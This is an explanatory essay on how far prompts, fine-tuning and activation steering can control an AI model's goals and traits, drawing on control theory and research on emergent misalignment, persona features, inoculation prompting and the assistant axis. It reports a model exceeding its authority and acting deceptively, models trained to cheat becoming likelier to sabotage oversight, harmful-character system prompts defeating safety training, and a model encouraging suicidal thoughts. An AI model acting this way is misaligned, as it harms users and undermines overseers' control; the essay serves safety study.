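Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's account didn't name. Without failure rates for both models, outsiders can't tell how much worse it would have been in use. It might have exceeded its authority once in ten tasks or once in ten thousand.

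## Changing goals and traits: what control has been achieved

OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority. Developers can try to correct such a fault in a model's policy by changing its instructions, training it further, or altering its activations while it runs. Engineers worked out conditions for controlling machines long before language models existed, and these help in judging how much control each method gives.

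### Which states an input can reach

In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs guide a system, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Take a cart on a straight track, with position p and speed s, and suppose the driver can change the speed by any amount u at each step:

new p = p + s

new s = s + u

The cart is at rest at position 0, and the driver wants it at position 3 with a speed of −1. She first chooses the input u = 3, which leaves the cart at 0 with a speed of 3. She then chooses u = −4, and the cart moves to 3 while its speed falls to −1. To reach any target position a and speed b, she chooses u = a and then u = b − a.

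Now give the driver a control that shifts the position directly but has no effect on the speed:

new p = p + s + u

new s = s

She can put the cart anywhere on the track, but no input changes its speed. If the speed is 1, she can keep the cart in place by choosing u = −1 at every step, but it rolls away as soon as she stops.

Rudolf Kalman's test for linear systems like these compares a push's immediate effect with its effect one step later. If we write each effect as (position, speed), a push on the speed gives (0, 1) and then (1, 1), and combinations of these two produce every possible state. A push on the position gives (1, 0) both times, and no combination of these changes the speed.

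Someone who can set every weight in a network can switch it in one step to any function its design allows, but this ability is of little use without knowing which weights produce the desired function. A driver controlling her speed can use equations to work out which inputs she needs, but nobody has an equation that turns "respect the user's wishes" into a list of weights.

### What control of a goal requires

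Suppose the developers of the server agent want it to respect the user's wishes instead of minimizing the bill. The first requirement is reach, meaning that some change available to them has to produce that aim. The change also has to be precise, because an agent that respects the user's wishes is easy to confuse with one that wants the user's approval. It should have few side effects, such as a new reluctance to shut down unused servers. It has to persist through new prompts, long conversations and later training. The developers also need a way to check all of this so that they know when to stop adjusting the agent.

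The controls must also be varied enough to deal with whatever can go wrong. W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, called this requisite variety. A thermostat that can only switch on a heater can't cool a room in a heatwave. Or suppose twelve different disturbances can occur, and any given response leads to a different result for each one. A controller with three responses can then produce the same result for at most three disturbances, so at least four different results remain possible.

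*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) includes requisite variety among its conditions for being in control. The others are the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and subsystems whose goals fit the overall one. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a company can be in control of its backups by keeping a copy that the agent can't access, even if it has no influence over the agent's aims. This is often cheaper than influencing those aims, but it won't help a company that wants the agent to judge well which servers matter.

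### Prompts as inputs

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether a user could bring a chatbot to any state by choosing the right prompts, where the state is the recent text of the conversation. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model almost certain to produce it. They concluded that well-trained chatbots are controllable if sentences with the same meaning count as one.

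The conclusion depends on a strong assumption. Soatto and colleagues prove that a user can control the last few tokens of the text if changing the token at a certain position, with everything else fixed, always changes the next token and can produce any token in the vocabulary. Ordinary language models don't meet this condition, since "The kettle is" and "The pan is" can both lead to "hot". Soatto and colleagues instead assume that a well-trained model is effectively one-to-one between meanings. They don't prove this, and they say that searching all possible inputs is impossible in practice.

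If they are right, the prompts that let an owner bring the model to any state would let an adversary do the same, as Soatto and colleagues point out. They suggest that designers could build safeguards into token sampling to keep the model from reaching undesirable states.

Reach can also be measured. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat a model as a sealed box, send it many prompts and record which outputs come back. Suppose there are N kinds of output and a researcher wants to find every kind that turns up with probability at least p. The chance of missing a particular one in m attempts is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any is at most N times that. For the total to stay below δ,

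m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

With ten kinds of output and both p and δ at 5%, 104 prompts are enough. The researcher then repeats the procedure from many opening texts and keeps only the outputs that the model reached from all of them.

Cheng and colleagues asked three small models, with three or four billion parameters, to write text at a given level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the model received automatic feedback on whether its text was too formal or too informal, and by how much. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach every level within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach every level from at least 90% of opening texts, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. The feedback often made the models overshoot.

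A model can reach every level without following the user's request. For example, it could write at level 0.3 whenever the user asked for 0.6, and at 0.6 whenever the user asked for 0.3. In a test of larger Qwen models without examples, the range of reachable levels grew with model size, up to the largest model at 14 billion parameters. But that model's output still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, while choosing levels at random would give an average error of 0.33.

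Other requests were much easier. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing an even or odd number on request, or a string of a given length. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees apply only to the prompts, opening texts and measurements that the researcher chose. They therefore recommend testing controllability case by case. This is sensible, but customers may still send prompts that developers haven't tested.

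### When instructions conflict with training

An instruction can also contradict what the developers trained a model to do. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They asked harmful questions, either alone or after a system prompt (text that an operator places before the conversation) that told the model to play a character likely to comply, such as an extremist. The system prompt raised the share of harmful replies from between 0.5% and 4.5% to between 65.3% and 88.5%.

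These rates show how quickly an instruction can undo a disposition that took extensive training to instil. They don't show how a current commercial system would respond, because the prompts came from a collection designed to defeat safety training and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models can overstep their limits even without an adversary, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

Instructions therefore meet some of the requirements well and others poorly. They can change a wide range of behaviour, they require almost no resources, and anyone can check their effect on a given task. Their precision depends on the request. Their effects persist very little, because they leave the weights unchanged and the next person to write a prompt may ask for something else.

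### Training on insecure code

Training changes a model's weights, so its effects last into new conversations, but it may change much more than its designers intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the team called emergent misalignment.

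Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They then asked each model 44 unrelated questions and counted the replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

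Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers didn't, so the effect doesn't come from just any narrow training. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code the share had to reach three quarters.

Rates of misaligned answers depend heavily on the set-up. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

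Wang and colleagues also found broad misalignment when they trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning and rewarded inaccurate answers. They ran this experiment because another language model had written the earlier wrong answers, and the wording of those answers might have trained the models to be malicious. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and receives only a score. A score carries far less information than a written answer, which suggests that the malicious behaviour was already easy for the model to produce. Some of the retrained models described adopting a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

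So if the server agent's developers rewarded it for closing tickets with careless fixes, it might become careless or hostile elsewhere too. This doesn't always happen. Models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on the 44 questions, though they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### A feature for a toxic character

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, which gave them 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the model was trained on wrong answers, and increased each one in the original model to see whether it produced misaligned replies. Ten had a strong effect.

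The strongest feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters in the pre-training text, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from those of the retrained models made them behave better. Changes in this feature distinguished every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

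The feature could work as a warning. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was wrong, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment. It also rose in the models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. But Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for and could produce it at will. They acknowledge that finding an unknown problem would be harder.

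A little further training repaired most of the damage. Researchers took the model trained on insecure code and gave it 35 training steps on secure code, using fewer than 200 examples. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, lowered the score to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had mostly suppressed the broad misbehaviour and left more of the original habit in place. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour didn't fully return to their level before the insecure-code training.

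So training can change many of a model's goals and traits, but not precisely. It is harder to judge how long these changes last. A change that persists through thousands of conversations may disappear after a few minutes of further training. This helps developers undo mistakes, but good traits may be just as easy to remove.

### Changing the stated reason

Developers can make training more precise without changing the answers the model learns from. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

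They first tried this with harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned to do both everywhere. They then trained another copy on the same answers, with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. When tested without that instruction, this copy replied in English, often still in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish in ordinary letters.

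The method also works against emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code showed far less general misalignment when the training examples began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", although they still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent.

The content of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues compared an instruction that described the insecure code with a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention any errors, and only the accurate description worked. Instructions that mentioned "malice" also worked better than those that mentioned only "evil".

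Gradient descent probably explains this. Training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a model gives the first word of a Spanish reply a probability of 1% normally, but 90% after an instruction to speak Spanish. The push is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. Because the instruction already makes the Spanish reply likely, training with it should do less to make the model speak Spanish everywhere.

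To test this idea, Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on examples in capitalised Spanish, each preceded by "You are Bob". This worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, even though "You are Bob" doesn't mention the language. "You are Alice" was much less effective against capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

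Inoculation doesn't remove the trait completely. Inoculated models still gave misaligned answers in rare cases, and some system prompts could bring the broad misalignment back. One such prompt mentioned only writing code, without asking for malice or repeating the instruction from training. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to express the trait only in certain contexts. Their experiments covered only training on written answers, but they cite promising results from other researchers who used reinforcement learning.

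### What the persona account predicted

The persona selection model fits these results well. Under this model, training on insecure code causes emergent misalignment because such code suggests that its writer is malicious. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation in the same way: writing flawed code for a customer who asked for it does not suggest malice.

The account also covers stranger cases. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to give the number of US states as 38, as though it were the 19th century. Another model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but not on any examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to be Pangolin, it responded in German.

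But Marks and colleagues published their account in February 2026, after these experiments, and they present the experiments as surprising results that the account explains. OpenAI's work comes closer to a prediction. Wang and colleagues expected the representations behind emergent misalignment to form during pre-training, so they trained their autoencoder on pre-training text, and the strongest feature they found corresponded to a type of character. The search could have found something else, such as a feature for programming errors. Still, they interpreted the feature as a character only after selecting it for its effect on misalignment.

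One of Tan and colleagues' results is harder to explain on this account. Models trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, also became misaligned, though most people with odd taste in music don't want to harm anyone. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models nevertheless treat such answers as a sign of malice, and the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction did reduce the misalignment. They may be right, but such an association is easy to propose once the result is known.

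Researchers could use the persona account to make predictions by measuring these associations before training. For example, they could have the untrained model continue stories about people who love recorder solos and count how often those people turn out to be cruel. They could do the same for many other traits, rank the traits by these counts, and publish the ranking before training a model on each one. If the ranking predicted which models became misaligned, that would support the persona account, because the prediction could easily have been wrong.

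### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights. It adds numbers to the activations while the model runs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version called persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method starts from a written description of a trait, such as flattery, and automatically produces one group of replies that show the trait and another that don't. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

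v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

The operator steers the model by replacing each activation vector h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait, and a negative α suppresses it. Suppose flattering replies have average activations of (4, 1) and neutral ones (1, 2). Then v is the difference, (3, −1), and steering with α = −0.5 changes the activations (2, 2) to (0.5, 2.5).

The same vector can serve as a linear probe, which monitors the model without changing it. The average flattering reply scores 3 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 11, and the average neutral reply scores 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. An operator could flag any reply that scores above 6, the midpoint.

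The vector captures every difference between the two groups, including unintended ones. If the flattering replies were also longer, steering against flattery would shorten the model's answers. Shou and Guan (2026) tried to avoid this when studying jealousy in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*. They wrote 200 pairs of short stories for each factor that might cause jealousy, varying only that factor within each pair. As a placebo, they also computed a direction for whether the story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday, which shouldn't affect jealousy.

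### The assistant axis

Lu and colleagues used a similar method to find a direction for the Assistant. They had each model answer 240 questions as 275 characters, from a reviewer to a ghost, and averaged its activations for each character. They then subtracted the average over all characters from the model's usual activations as the Assistant. The result, which they call the assistant axis, measures how far a model is from its usual character.

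Moving a model away from the Assistant made it more likely to adopt another identity. When told to be an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally still identified itself as a language model, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma models began writing mystical, theatrical prose. Moving the models towards the Assistant made them much less likely to give harmful answers when playing a dangerous character, usually because they redirected the conversation to something harmless.

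Models also drift along this axis without any steering. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations with various kinds of users. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but little of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

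To prevent this, the researchers set a minimum τ for how strongly the activations point towards the Assistant. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

h' = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Activation capping, as Lu and colleagues call it, uses the same edit that raises a probe's score to a chosen level, but only when the score h·v is below that level, τ. It should have fewer side effects than adding a fixed vector every time, because it leaves ordinary replies mostly unchanged.

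They tried capping in different layers and at different strengths on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The best settings cut harmful replies to the dangerous-character prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Capping also stopped Llama from encouraging the distressed user.

The 60% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the settings that did best on these tests. Even a 60% reduction leaves a good deal of harm, since a prompt that worked 80% of the time before would still work about 32% of the time.

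### Where steering fails

Moving a model along a single axis cannot correct every fault. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. An operator who can only move the model closer to the Assistant must treat both the same way. Distance along the axis correlated only moderately with harmful replies, between 0.39 and 0.52.

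The same push can also have different effects on different inputs. Suppose a later part of the network responds only when an activation exceeds 5. Adding 3 to an activation of 4 will trigger it, but adding 3 to an activation of 1 will not. Adding 5 would trigger it in both cases, but stronger pushes tend to make the text worse. Wang and colleagues had to limit their steering so that no more than 10% of replies became incoherent.

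In the maze network, adding a vector and subtracting it didn't have opposite effects, so a vector that reliably removes a behaviour may not be useful for producing it. Developers should test each use separately.

Researchers have also compared steering with prompting. *AxBench* (2025) tested ways of making a model's replies involve a chosen concept, and reported that even simple baselines such as prompting did better than sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputed this, reporting that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines. It used AxBench's ratings on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and material from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The disagreement suggests that the ranking depends on how researchers build and select the features.

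Neither result settles which method is better for safety. Models readily mention a concept when asked. But when the prompt itself is the problem, as with the dangerous characters, an operator needs a control that the user's text can't simply override. A steering vector might do worse than a prompt on AxBench and still be more useful against a jailbreak.

### A changed goal or a changed expression

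All this work measures traits more directly than goals. If a model recommends robbing a bank, that doesn't show that it would keep working towards a robbery if someone blocked its first attempt. The 44 questions about emergent misalignment and the questions about dangerous characters each call for a single reply. Evidence about goals would have to come from longer tasks in which the model could pursue an outcome by several routes.

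Steering is like holding the cart in place by shifting its position at every step. The model behaves differently while the operator intervenes, but its weights don't change, so the old behaviour can return when the intervention stops. An operator who runs the model on its own servers might not mind, because the cap would be part of the deployed agent, like the sampling settings, and would help determine its policy on every input. If anyone can download the weights, though, the cap offers no protection against a user who deletes it.

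Training is harder to classify. It alters the weights, but the inoculated models and the one repaired with health advice retained some effects of their earlier training, even though they looked well behaved on the standard questions.

Suppose the developers retrain the server agent to respect the user's wishes, then block the command it usually uses to turn off servers. If the agent still looks for another way to turn off a server that the user wants kept on, its goal hasn't changed. The developers should repeat the test with many different system prompts, since a few might bring the old behaviour back. They could also look for internal features that were active when the agent was still trying to minimise the bill, and check whether these remain active while it appears to cooperate.

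The developers could also test how quickly the agent relearns its old behavior. They could reward both the retrained agent and a fresh one, which had never pursued the lowest bill, for cutting costs against the user's wishes. If the fresh agent needed 2,000 examples to learn this and the retrained one needed only 50, the retraining had probably left intact much of what produced the old behavior. What remained might be the old goal, or only the skill of finding servers to shut down. To tell these apart, the developers could ask both agents to list the cheapest servers to close in a simulation where the user wants them closed. If the two agents do equally well, a difference in skill is unlikely to explain why the retrained one relearned the behavior so quickly.
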